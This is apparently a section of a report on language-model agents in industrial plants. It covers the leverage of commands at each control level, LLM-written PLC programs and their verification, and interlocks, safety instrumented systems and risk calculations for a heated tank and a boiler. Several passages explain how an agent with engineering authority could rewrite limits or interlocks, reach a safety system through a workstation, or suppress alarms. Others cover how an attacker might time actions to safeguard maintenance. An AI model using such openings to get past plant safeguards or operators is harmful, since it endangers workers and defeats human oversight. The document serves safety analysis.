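At level 1, an agent could read the PLC's inputs and internal values and change numbers the program uses. A change takes effect at the next scan unless the program overwrites it first. Changing the program itself would require engineering authority. No operator can react within a scan, so the equipment relies mostly on automatic protection from the program's own limits, interlocks and the safety system. The worst ordinary outcome is a machine that shuts down or wears out early.

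Vyas and Mercangöz let a model directly set the power of two laboratory heaters, in place of a PID loop. On the real heaters, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 missed the target temperature by an average of 1.0 °C, compared with 0.8 °C for PID. In a simulation that paused while the model generated its response, its average error was about three times that of PID. The newer GPT-4o made smoother changes but did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, and two smaller models that ran on a local computer did worse still.

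Some of the errors came from bad physics. In one example the model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter, and that one overheated. In another it ignored the heat that the heaters lose to the air. It also tended to calculate the whole interval in a single step, and its forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 °C too high. A PID loop avoids such mistakes because it forecasts very little and constantly corrects its output. The experiment limited each heater to 0.3 watts, so a wrong command could do little more than warm a circuit board.

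Vyas and Mercangöz also tested whether models could plan a recovery from a fault. They drew diagrams of up to 25 operating states with the permitted moves between them, and asked for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. Other software checked each route and sent it back if it contained a forbidden move. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five corrections, usually at the first attempt. The smallest model failed on most of the larger diagrams, often because it repeated a route the software had already rejected.

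The two researchers note that the heaters were small and slow and had a single target to follow, and that the diagrams were random and didn't come from a plant's alarms or interlocks. They also note that cloud-hosted models add unpredictable delays and stop working if the connection fails. They suggest that such agents should advise on faults and setpoint changes before anyone lets them control a process directly, and they still prefer PID for loops that can't tolerate delay.

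An agent can command little at level 0, below the controller. The steam valve follows an electric signal from the PLC, and a simple thermometer accepts no commands. Many modern instruments do hold a small configuration, such as the range of temperatures that their signal covers. Someone who can change it can make the PLC, the operator and the historian all receive a wrong temperature. The effect is immediate and is limited mostly by physical factors: how fast the valve can move, how much steam the pipe can carry, and whether a second thermometer gives a different reading. CISA and ASD's ACSC treat level 0 mainly as a source of data for models elsewhere.

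### Learned controllers before language models

Other kinds of machine-learning software have run industrial equipment for years, and their owners gave them authority in stages. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. At the time, the system only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them.

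Two years later DeepMind and Google let the system act by itself. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre's own control system, which checked it against local limits before applying it. The engineers gave up some savings by confining the system to a narrower range than they could have allowed. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could return to ordinary control at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30 per cent.

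*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a later trial of a related method at two other facilities. This suggests that the results at Google's own data centres don't fully transfer to other buildings.

In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller adjust valves in one distillation section of a chemical plant for 35 days. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and operators had previously adjusted these valves by hand because ordinary control loops could not handle the process. The controller had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on a simulator rather than on the plant. In 2023, after about a year of further use, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently and reported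 that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual operation.

These successes are encouraging for AI in plants, but they are weak evidence about language models. Both controllers could only choose numbers for a fixed list of settings, and nobody could redirect them with a sentence in a maintenance note. A language model with a general tool for writing values can take many more actions, and engineers can't try them all on a simulator beforehand.

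### Fast on one unit, slow on many

Leverage does not simply grow as an agent gets closer to the valve. Suppose a wrong command affects *n* units and pushes each one away from normal at a rate *r*. Somebody corrects it after a time *T*, and the limits on each unit allow a deviation of at most *D*. A rough measure of the total effect is then:

total deviation = *n* × min(*rT*, *D*)

Access to lower levels mostly increases *r*, and may increase *D* if it gets around a limit. Access to higher levels increases *n*. For example, an agent might wrongly leave one tank's steam valve fully open in manual mode. The alarm sounds after seven minutes, and an operator takes another five to respond. By then the water in that tank is about 8.6 °C too hot. If the company has 40 tanks that share a recipe, an agent could instead lower the recipe's temperature by 10 °C. Each tank would change slowly, but the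 changes would add up to 400 °C across the 40 tanks, more than 40 times the error in the single tank.

The time *T* also tends to be longer for commands from higher levels. The control system is built to detect when an open steam valve pushes a temperature away from its setpoint. A wrong recipe leaves the tanks at their setpoints, so the error goes undetected until a person or a laboratory test finds it.

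Adding up degrees is crude because it can't compare different harms, such as a worker who may be scalded by water that is too hot and food that may spoil in water that is too cool. Higher levels also look more powerful in the tank example partly because the tank heats so slowly. For some equipment, a fast command to a single unit is clearly worse than a higher-level command, because it may break a machine before anybody can respond.

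The trade-off between speed and breadth also depends on how a company connects its agents. Hofmann and colleagues suggest putting their tools on a central server, so that models in different departments can read and write machine values. An agent given the details of 40 tanks could change 40 setpoints in about a minute, without waiting for the next batch or for the quality manager. It would combine the speed of level 2 with the breadth of level 3, and the owner would lose the time to reconsider that the slower route allowed.

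For the heated tank and the company that owns it, the levels compare as follows:

| Level | Can read | Could change | Delay before equipment responds | What stands in between | Worst ordinary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Orders, stock, site summaries | Purchases, production targets | Days to months | Buyers, suppliers, planners | Several sites stop for lack of supplies |
| 3 | Recipes, schedules, repair histories, past measurements | Recipes, schedules, maintenance orders, records | Minutes to days; months for a postponed test | Quality staff, supervisors, PLC limits | Spoiled food from every tank that shares a recipe |
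| 2 | Live values and alarms | Setpoints, modes, alarms | Under a second to about a minute | PLC limits, operators, safety systems | One unit spoils a batch or shuts down |
| 1 | PLC inputs and internal values | Values that the control program uses | 1–100 milliseconds | Program limits, interlocks, safety systems | One machine shuts down or wears out early |
| 0 | Raw measurements | Instrument configuration | Almost none | Physical limits, second sensors | One false reading misleads the levels above |

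## When a model writes the control program

An agent that changes the tank's setpoint works within a program that an engineer wrote earlier. The part that holds the ceiling amounts to one line:

setpoint in use = min(setpoint requested, 70 °C)

This line limits an agent with operating authority, but an agent with engineering authority can rewrite it, which can raise the limit *D* in the measure *n* × min(*rT*, *D*). A faulty program can also lengthen *T*, because an error in a line about a rare condition may have no effect for years, until the condition occurs, whereas a wrong setpoint shows up within minutes.

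The engineering workstation holds the programs' source text, the compiler and the connection for downloading, which means copying a finished program into a PLC. It can therefore replace a PLC's program, often for many PLCs, whereas an operator's screen can only send values that the program accepts. Both can appear as level 2 computers on the Purdue map when they share a network, so an owner who confines an agent to level 2 still has to decide whether the agent may use the workstation.

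If a model only writes code for an engineer to download, its leverage depends on which mistakes the engineer and the plant's tests let through.

### From a written description to a download

A control program usually starts as a control narrative, a prose document in which process engineers describe what the plant should do. With a language model, the work then goes roughly like this:

1. The model turns the narrative into a program, either as text or as a diagram of connected blocks.
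2. A compiler translates the program into a form the PLC can run, and rejects it if it is malformed.
3. Other software runs the program against a simulated plant, or tries to prove that it has certain properties.
4. An engineer reviews the program and corrects it.
5. The engineer downloads it to the PLC.

Early systems concentrated on the first three steps. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) returned error messages from a compiler and a proof tool to the model so it could try again, with an engineer's help if needed. This raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent. Later that year, *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) automated the loop with several agents. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that Agents4PLC, using GPT-4o, produced provably correct programs for 68 per cent of easy tasks and 42 per cent of medium ones.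 The test had only 23 tasks, and both systems used models that are now old.

ABB, a large supplier of distributed control systems, has since tried something closer to a real engineering project. Its *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to turn narratives into function block diagrams, in which engineers connect ready-made blocks such as a PID controller. The model picks the blocks that a section of the narrative needs, recognises the control strategy, connects the blocks and adds alarm limits and interlocks. Ordinary code then draws the diagram in the engineer's usual programming tool. Because the blocks come from a tested library, the model can make fewer kinds of mistakes than if it wrote everything from scratch.

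The published test covered 65 sections from narratives describing ten plants. A language model wrote the narratives too, and control engineers checked that they were realistic. GPT-5 recognised the control strategy every time, made 98.6 per cent of the main connections correctly and got 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In the other five, it made up a value or missed one that the narrative gave.

The connection score leaves out glue logic (the true-or-false expressions, timers and arithmetic between the blocks) because there are many valid ways to write it. Interlocks consist mostly of such logic, so the omission is large, and nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant. Koziolek and colleagues report that the model correctly combined interlock rules from separate sentences. But where the test library made a safety feature awkward to build, the model sometimes improvised and sometimes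 left the feature out.

Kersting and Benndorf, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gave their agent information about the signals, signal labels and running programs of one particular plant, a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The signal lists were not enough, so the researchers also had to tell the model where the discs were stored and which way the conveyor belt ran. The agent has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and deploying it to the PLC. An engineer triggers the compilation and confirms the deployment.

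Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured a success rate. In their example dialogue, the code goes straight from successful compilation to the PLC, which is reasonable for a machine that handles metal discs. On a machine that could hurt someone, this would skip the step where most of the remaining errors would be found. The researchers say that judging correctness takes hardware tests or expert review.

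### How often the programs work

Success rates for generated programs depend heavily on what counts as success. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* compares each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, used a proof tool to check 117 small programs against a list of required properties, and passed a program if it met at least 80 per cent of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected programs to simulated conveyors, grippers and lifts and looked at where the workpieces ended up. All three tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

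| What the program had to do | GPT-5.5's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 97% | *Compilation Is Not Correctness* |
| Give the right outputs after every scan | 84% | *Compilation Is Not Correctness* |
| Meet at least 80% of the required properties | 72% alone, 82% with added tools and checks | Tu and colleagues |
| Complete an easy task in a simulated plant | 84% | Kim and colleagues |
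| Complete a hard task in a simulated plant | 25% | Kim and colleagues |

The rows cover different tasks, so they don't form a single scale. The last two rows share a method, and the drop between them comes from the need for coordination in the hard tasks, where several independent jobs share equipment. In the easy tasks, a program performs one basic function. Stronger models have come out since and would probably narrow the gap.

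In one of the failures in *PLCWorld*, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes a little slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything. Kim and colleagues also counted broken safety rules, such as moving a device when its interlock forbids it. On hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke at least one such rule in 65 per cent of runs involving positioning equipment and 32 per cent of runs involving handling workpieces.

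Faults can also be brief. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* examines 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave a wrong output at some point. By the final scan, 98 of them had the right outputs again, so a test that checked only that scan would have passed them. In a circuit with a start button, even one wrong scan could set a motor running. Accuracy also fell with length, from 87 per cent of programs across eight models when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 49 per cent when it had more than 80.

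It isn't clear how much automatic checking during generation helps. Tu and colleagues found that their tools improved the results of all seven models they tried. When Kim and colleagues adapted the same system to their simulated plants, it completed fewer hard tasks than GPT-5.5 alone. The adaptation and its limited budget may partly explain this.

### What a proof covers

The proof tools in these systems are model checkers, which are unrelated to language models. A model checker takes a program and a property, such as "the setpoint in use never exceeds 70 °C". It examines every state the program could reach under any sequence of inputs, whereas a test covers only the sequences somebody thought to try. It either proves the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that violates it.

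Formal verification can be very useful when a control program is too complex to test fully. The GSI particle accelerator in Germany has a PLC program that keeps people out of areas with radiation, and it has too many possible configurations for anyone to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, checked the whole program against GSI's requirements. They found discrepancies, which the teams corrected, and writing the requirements in a formal notation removed some ambiguities. The program also used ready-made functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The specialists had to reconstruct these from the documentation and from simulations, so the proof depends on the accuracy of those reconstructions.

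A proof shows that the code has the stated properties. It doesn't show that those properties cover everything that could go wrong. Suppose the food factory wants to save steam at night and asks a model for a program with three properties:

- From 06:00 to 22:00, the setpoint is 60 °C.
- At all other times, the setpoint is 40 °C.
- The setpoint in use never exceeds 70 °C.

The language model writes the program, and a model checker proves all three properties. At 06:00 the program changes the setpoint to 60 °C, as specified, and the first shift starts washing equipment. But the water is still at 40 °C. At 84 seconds per degree it needs 28 minutes to warm up, and longer if the workers are drawing it off. The program contains no error, yet every morning the factory washes its first load of equipment in water that is too cool.

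The three properties describe the temperature setpoint, but the equipment's hygiene depends on the actual temperature of the water. An engineer could add a fourth property, that the program permits washing only while the measured temperature is at least 58 °C. A checker could prove this property too, but someone has to think of it first. Simulating the tank's slow heating would have revealed the problem, and so would asking someone who works the early shift.

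Properties can be wrong as well as incomplete. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues took from the Agents4PLC project, they found defects in the checks for 43 of them. Some properties contradicted each other, and some were true of any program. The checker also cannot evaluate some properties. In a separate batch, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers, so it might not have been able to determine whether an alarm sounds after a thirty-second delay.

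The risk is greater when a model writes both the program and the properties it is checked against. Kim and colleagues describe a program that had to hand a workpiece to a receiving device. The program waited for the device to confirm receipt before letting go, but the device could confirm only after the release, so the workpiece never moved. The generated properties contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed the check. GSI and CERN had separate teams write the requirements, the code and the proofs, which makes it less likely that one misreading gets into all three, but two copies of the same model would provide much less protection.

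### Reviewing a change before anyone makes it

Management of change is the procedure a plant uses to review and approve an alteration before anyone carries it out. In the United States, a federal safety rule requires this procedure at sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, for every change except a like-for-like replacement. The written procedure must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who authorises it. Many plants the rule doesn't cover do something similar, partly because unreviewed changes have contributed to past accidents.

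Suppose the food factory wants to raise the tank's maximum temperature from 70 to 75 °C for a new product. The engineer writes down the reason. Somebody checks that the hoses can take the heat and that workers won't scald themselves, and somebody else checks whether the 65 °C alarm still makes sense. After a manager signs, the engineer tests the new program on a copy, downloads it while the tank is idle, keeps the old version and tells the operators. This procedure works well for changes that people know they are making, but less well for unintended ones, such as an altered timer forty lines further down in the program, because somebody has to notice the alteration before anyone can question it.

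Koziolek and colleagues rely on such existing checks to keep generated logic safe. They point out that industry already simulates new logic, runs a factory acceptance test (in which the customer tries the system before delivery), and monitors the logic in operation. This is a fair argument for a new plant, but an acceptance test before delivery can't cover a program that somebody alters five years later. The plant then has to rely mostly on its own review.

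Generating the control program doesn't shorten that review. *Spec2Control* estimates a saving of 94 to 96 per cent by comparing the 86 to 128 minutes it takes to build a diagram by hand with the 5 minutes it takes to fix a generated one. This leaves out the time spent checking that the logic does what it should, which Koziolek and colleagues put at a median of 42.8 minutes per section with either method. With the check included, the saving is still large, at 63 to 72 per cent, but checking would rise from between a quarter and a third of the engineer's time to about nine-tenths.

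In a 40-hour week, the same engineer could finish about 50 sections instead of 14 to 19. GPT-5 made roughly one alarm error for every 13 sections, so 50 sections would contain about four errors. If the engineer caught 90% of them, one would get through every two or three weeks. Koziolek and colleagues did not measure how often people make the same mistakes, and people may be no better. Even if the error rates are equal, making three times as many changes would let three times as many errors through, assuming engineers don't rush their checks to keep up.

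Tu and colleagues, who work at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, put their system into KUKA's engineering software. According to internal project reports, it cut development time by an average of 45 per cent. One practitioner described finishing all the PLC programs for an urgent customer job in a day, while a typical custom project takes one person about a month. If a month's worth of code reaches reviewers in a day, they may feel pressure to shorten the review so that the code doesn't have to wait.

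Software can do some of the work of tracking edits and test results. The system built by Tu and colleagues confines the model's edits to the part of the program the engineer asked about, so there is less to compare. Any edit, however small, cancels all earlier test results, and the system doesn't report the work as complete until the new version passes the required checks. This prevents an engineer from approving one version and downloading another. The system would not have helped with the cool water at 06:00, because the program would have passed every check on the list.

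## Interlocks, safety systems and physical barriers

Plants with serious hazards keep some safeguards outside the control program, so that rewriting the program doesn't remove them. Some run on separate computers, and some contain no software. A network message can change some of these safeguards, but the most it can do to others is create the conditions that trigger them.

The heated tank isn't dangerous enough to need most of these protections, so the boiler that supplies its steam is a better example. A burner heats water in a closed steel vessel, and a loop in a PLC adjusts the fuel to hold the steam at 7 bar. If the burner kept firing while no steam could leave, the vessel could eventually burst. In this made-up boiler, the control program accepts setpoints up to 8 bar, a separate safety system shuts off the fuel at 9 bar, and a relief valve opens at 10 bar, the highest pressure the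 vessel's maker allows.

### From setpoint limits to concrete walls

A setpoint can be within a limit like the boiler's or the tank's 70 °C ceiling and still be wrong for the equipment's current state. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated chemical reactor whose cooling system gradually clogs. The cooling valve opens further to compensate, and once it is fully open, only reducing the inflow of material keeps the temperature down. The reactor may then be unable to hold a setpoint that it could hold a month earlier, so the tutorial recommends testing each proposed setpoint in a simulation first.

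Interlocks take the equipment's condition into account. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes them from trips. An interlock blocks actions by the operator or the control system that could start a hazard, and it releases by itself when the condition has passed. A trip brings the equipment to a safe state once a measurement has gone past a limit, and it should normally stay in force until a person resets it. Many engineers call both interlocks.

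*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) sets out some typical interlock rules for small test systems. A machine may not turn while something interrupts its light curtain, a sensor that detects a hand or body crossing a beam. A tank's inlet valve may not open when the tank is nearly full, and its heater may not switch on when the contents are already hot. In a PLC, such a rule applies to every command, whoever sent it. But the rule is code in the same PLC as the control loop, so an agent with engineering authority can change both, and one fault in the PLC can disable both. Taukoor and colleagues, who study how models judge commands, assume that the controller and the hardware interlocks work as specified. That assumption is fair if the agent has only operating authority, but not if it can edit the controller's program.

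A hard-wired interlock works through the electrical circuit itself. A boiler might have a float switch wired into the fuel valve's power supply. When the water gets too low, the float drops and the switch opens, which cuts power to the valve and lets a spring close it. The PLC can keep sending the "open" command, but no current reaches the valve. The switch has no network address or program, so an agent could at most read its position, and only if someone has wired that signal to the PLC.

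Confirming that an interlock is hard-wired takes some care. HSE warns that modern motor switchgear may contain programmable parts that receive digital messages. It advises engineers to wire the trip signal straight to the final contactor, the switch that carries the motor's current.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and final devices, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state. In the boiler it would work like this:

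1. Three pressure sensors, separate from the one in the control loop, measure the steam.
2. A safety controller compares them and acts when at least two read above 9 bar.
3. It cuts the power to a second fuel valve, which a spring then closes.
4. The burner stays off until a person resets the system.

With this two-out-of-three vote, one broken sensor can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause a needless one. A power failure also closes the valve, which is the safe position for a burner. The first edition of the main standard for such systems, IEC (2003), calls for a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety controller.

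Whether an agent can communicate with an SIS depends on how engineers have connected it. The standard lets an SIS exchange information with the ordinary control system, typically so that operators can see its status. The control system may also write a few chosen values to the SIS, as long as someone confirms that the right selection has arrived. In a batch plant, for example, the safety limits may depend on the recipe, so an agent that can select recipes might affect which limit applies. The SIS also has an engineering connection for changing its program. The standard requires access protection on that connection and notes that owners may have to unplug programming panels during normal operation. *PLCBench* lists Triton among the attacks showing that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations.

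Relief valves need no sensor or controller. A spring holds the boiler's relief valve shut, and at 10 bar the steam pushes it open and escapes. A rupture disc is a thin plate that bursts at a known pressure, and some turbines have a mechanical device that stops them if they spin too fast. None of these devices can receive a message, but they do have physical limits. For example, a relief valve protects the boiler only if it can release steam as fast as the burner can make it.

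Containment comes last. The vessel holds the dangerous material, and outer barriers limit the spread if it leaks. Around a fuel tank, the outer barrier is usually a bund, a wall or bank that holds the spilled liquid. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has separate parts on keeping fuel in its tank and on the secondary and tertiary containment around it. IEC also counts the size of a vessel as a possible safeguard. An agent cannot cause a site to release more of a chemical than it stores.

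| Safeguard | In the boiler | Can a networked agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limit | The program accepts at most 8 bar | Yes, with engineering authority |
| Interlock in the PLC | The burner can't start while its fan is off | Yes, with engineering authority |
| Hard-wired interlock | A float switch cuts the fuel valve's power | No |
| SIS | A separate controller shuts off the fuel at 9 bar | Only if a connection allows writing |
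| Relief valve | A spring-loaded valve opens at 10 bar | No |
| Containment | The vessel and the boiler-house walls | No |

"No" in this table refers to messages. An agent that writes maintenance orders might still lead a technician to postpone the relief valve's inspection.

### Integrity levels

Two international standards govern safety systems of this kind. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in general, and manufacturers of safety devices follow it. IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries, such as refining and chemicals, and is meant for the people who design and use a plant's SIS. The main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017, and IEC (2026) includes that version in its latest set. IEC 61508 is in its second edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

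Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the grade depends on its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. If the function acts more often or continuously, the grade depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | PFD | Reduces accidents by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour |
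|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The IEC says SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid needing them, because the reliability they require is hard to achieve and harder to maintain.

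A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. Suppose the boiler's sensors have a combined PFD of 0.001, the safety controller 0.0001 and the fuel valve 0.008. The shutdown fails if any one of these fails, so the function's PFD is roughly their sum, 0.0091, which is just within SIL 2. A perfect controller would lower the PFD by only about one per cent. HSE notes that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, so a sticking valve may matter more than anything in the software.

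Engineers may claim much less risk reduction for the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, if they count one of its functions as a safeguard, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in accidents (a PFD of 0.1). They also may not assume that the control system causes fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. To claim better figures, they have to build the control system to the safety standard.

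Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who sits on one of the committees behind the standard, explains that one control system may provide at most two safeguards in the same accident scenario, or only one if a fault in that system started it. Each safeguard should have its own sensors, input and output cards, and valves, and share only the central processor with the other safeguard or the part that failed. Marszal's calculations show that two such safeguards can reduce accidents a hundredfold but not a thousandfold, because a processor failure disables both. A backup controller doesn't solve this, since it takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed.

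Safety engineers have been wary of using AI inside the SIS. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 lets a plant use a general-purpose PLC for a SIL 2 function based on its past record, but only if the system does not use artificial intelligence. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is more permissive. It covers one class of AI-related software directly and a second class if the software also meets a companion specification. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A model outside the SIS must still be compatible with it. Vyas and Mercangöz expect that agents in regulated industries will need to comply with IEC 61511, and suggest measures such as a fixed fallback policy.

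### A worked calculation

Engineers estimate how often the safeguards will all fail with a layer-of-protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the PFD of each protection layer, meaning each independent safeguard that could stop the upset from becoming an accident:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

The following figures are for a hypothetical boiler. A fault in the ordinary control system pushes the pressure up once every ten years on average. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the rise one time in ten, which HSE gives as a typical figure for a well-designed system. The SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. Now suppose that an agent controls the pressure setpoint and the loop's mode, that the boiler reaches its alarm limit once a year, and that the alarm no longer helps, perhaps because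 the agent has acknowledged it.

| Events per year | Control fault | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the safeguards | 0.1 | 1 |
| Still rising after the alarm | 0.01 | 1 |
| Still rising after the SIS should have acted | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Accidents, after the relief valve should have opened | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The control fault leads to one accident per million years, and the agent to one per 10,000 years, a hundred times as often. More frequent demands raise the rate by a factor of ten, and the lost alarm raises it by another factor of ten. The SIS and the relief valve are as reliable as before. Both rates look negligible for a single boiler, but across 10,000 boilers the control fault would lead to one accident a century and the agent to one a year.

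One demand a year is also a strict standard for a busy agent. An agent that changes 50 values a day sends about 18,000 commands a year, and only one of them may get past the program's limits and drive up the pressure. Matching the control fault's rate would allow only one in about 180,000. Hofmann and colleagues gave each of their models 50 commands, which was enough to reveal the lost minus signs but far too few to measure errors this rare.

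HSE (2016) and Marszal disagree about when the alarm should count in the calculation, even when no agent is involved. In a presentation on human reliability, HSE would refuse credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, because the layer is then not independent. Marszal would allow credit if the alarm had its own sensor and shared only the processor. For an agent with wide authority over the control system, HSE's stricter view is safer, because the initial fault may also affect the alarm. Without that credit, the ordinary control fault would lead to one accident per 100,000 years, and the agent's accident rate would be only ten times higher.

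### More than one demand a year

The multiplication stops working when demands become frequent. To see why, consider where an SIS's PFD comes from. Some failures, such as a stuck valve, remain hidden until a test or an emergency reveals them. If such failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test the system at intervals of τ, a failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so:

PFD ≈ λτ/2

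If an SIS has one hidden failure every 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and is tested yearly, its PFD is 0.01. If the agent causes 100 demands a year, one arrives every few days, so the first demand after a failure would reveal it and somebody would repair the SIS. The SIS would therefore fail to stop roughly one demand every 50 years. The formula gives 100 × 0.01, or one a year, which is about 50 times too high.

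For this reason, IEC says that above one demand a year, engineers should normally judge the function by its dangerous failures per hour. In the example, 0.02 failures a year is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is within SIL 1. Even so, the function fails to act on the first demand after each breakdown, leaving the boiler dependent on its relief valve. Frequent trips may also wear out the valve, which would increase λ.

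A change in the demand rate also affects the testing schedule long before the formula stops being valid. As a rule of thumb, HSE suggests testing a protective system about ten times as often as the plant needs it. A yearly test is enough if demands come once in ten years, but if an agent raises that to once a year, technicians would have to test about every five weeks. An owner who adds an agent and keeps the old schedule may be relying on a PFD that engineers calculated for a plant with fewer demands.

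### Whether the layers fail separately

Multiplying PFDs is valid only if one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. IEC gives the example of a material that plugs both a relief valve and the sensors of the SIS. Suppose mineral scale from the boiler's water causes one in 20 of the SIS's failures and jams the relief valve each time. Scale then disables both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Adding about 0.0001 for separate failures that coincide gives 0.0006, six times the result of multiplying the two PFDs.

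A language-model agent could become a common cause of the same kind. If one agent controls the pressure, filters the alarms and schedules the safety tests, one misunderstanding about the boiler could affect all three. Each task may seem harmless when the owner approves it separately. The calculation needs to treat the three tasks as one source of failure, which probably means giving the agent's alarm filter no credit in any scenario that the agent can start.

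A deeper objection to using probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) for agents at all is that they mostly describe hardware that breaks at random. The IEC separates random failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from systematic ones, such as an error in a specification or a program, which they can't quantify statistically. A model's misreading of a manual is a systematic failure. It may recur whenever the same situation comes up, and hardware failure rates can't predict it.

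Deliberate action departs even further from the assumption. Suppose technicians take the SIS out of service for 1 per cent of the year. A random fault has a 1 per cent chance of falling in that period, which adds 0.01 to the PFD. A malicious user who can see the maintenance schedule may wait for that period, when the SIS is certain not to respond. Information about when a safeguard is out of service therefore deserves protection too, even though reading it moves no equipment.

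Some safeguards respond only to the physical process. A relief valve opens because of the pressure beneath it, whether that pressure was caused by a broken sensor, a model's error or an intruder. If nobody can tamper with the valve, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 applies in every case. The same is true of a safety instrumented system (SIS) that no agent can write to, provided that its sensors, logic and valves are truly separate from the control system and that nobody has disabled it. Only the frequency of demands is then uncertain, and the last two layers still stop 9,999 out of 10,000 demands.

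This reply is sound, but it depends on the separation. If an agent can use an engineering workstation that can reprogram the SIS, a cautious engineer would give the SIS no credit. The relief valve would then be the only layer left, and at one demand a year the boiler would have an accident once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000. It is easier to verify that the agent has no connection to that workstation than to verify any plausible improvement in the model's accuracy. The fault-tolerant control tutorial makes the related judgement that an agent's practical behaviour depends more on factors such as its validator and its integration with existing safety layers than on which family of models it uses.

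Even separate safeguards protect only against the events their designers considered. The IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into one flare, the stack where a plant burns off waste gas. Independent faults rarely affect several vessels in the same minute. An agent with authority over all of them makes simultaneous releases more plausible, so a plant that uses one has reason to recheck the capacity of its shared relief equipment.

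According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 extended the risk assessment to deliberate attacks. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 likewise requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, though BSI refers readers to separate security standards for the protective measures. For any scenario, it is useful to exclude every protection layer that a network message could change and repeat the calculation with the rest.

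### What the safeguards leave out

Safety systems exist mainly to protect people and the environment. The owner can choose to apply IEC 61511 to protecting equipment as well. If the wrong recipe left the food factory's equipment in water at 50 °C, the steam pressure would still be normal, so nothing in the boiler house would react.

Safety trips can miss wear in much the same way. An agent that moved the boiler's pressure between 6 and 8 bar every few minutes would stay within every limit in the example, but the repeated changes could fatigue the metal and shorten the life of the fuel valve. A trip at 9 bar would not catch this damage, though a vibration sensor or an inspection might.

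Shutdowns can be expensive even when they are the correct response. Marszal describes a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes may overheat, so the safety system puts out the flame. To restart, the operators must clear the furnace of any remaining gas and follow a lighting sequence. By then the product may be out of specification, and equipment downstream may also need restarting. Because the tubes can usually withstand a loss of flow for some time, some owners delay the shutdown and first let the ordinary control system turn the burners down to a minimum flame. This avoids many needless restarts, but it makes the plant's response depend more on the ordinary control system, which an agent may be able to change.

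If a boiler takes three hours to restart and an agent's bad setpoints trip it once a week, the factory loses 156 hours of steam a year, even though the SIS works correctly every time. A sensitive safety system can increase the leverage of someone who wants to stop production rather than hurt anyone, since a small change in pressure is enough to shut down the boiler.

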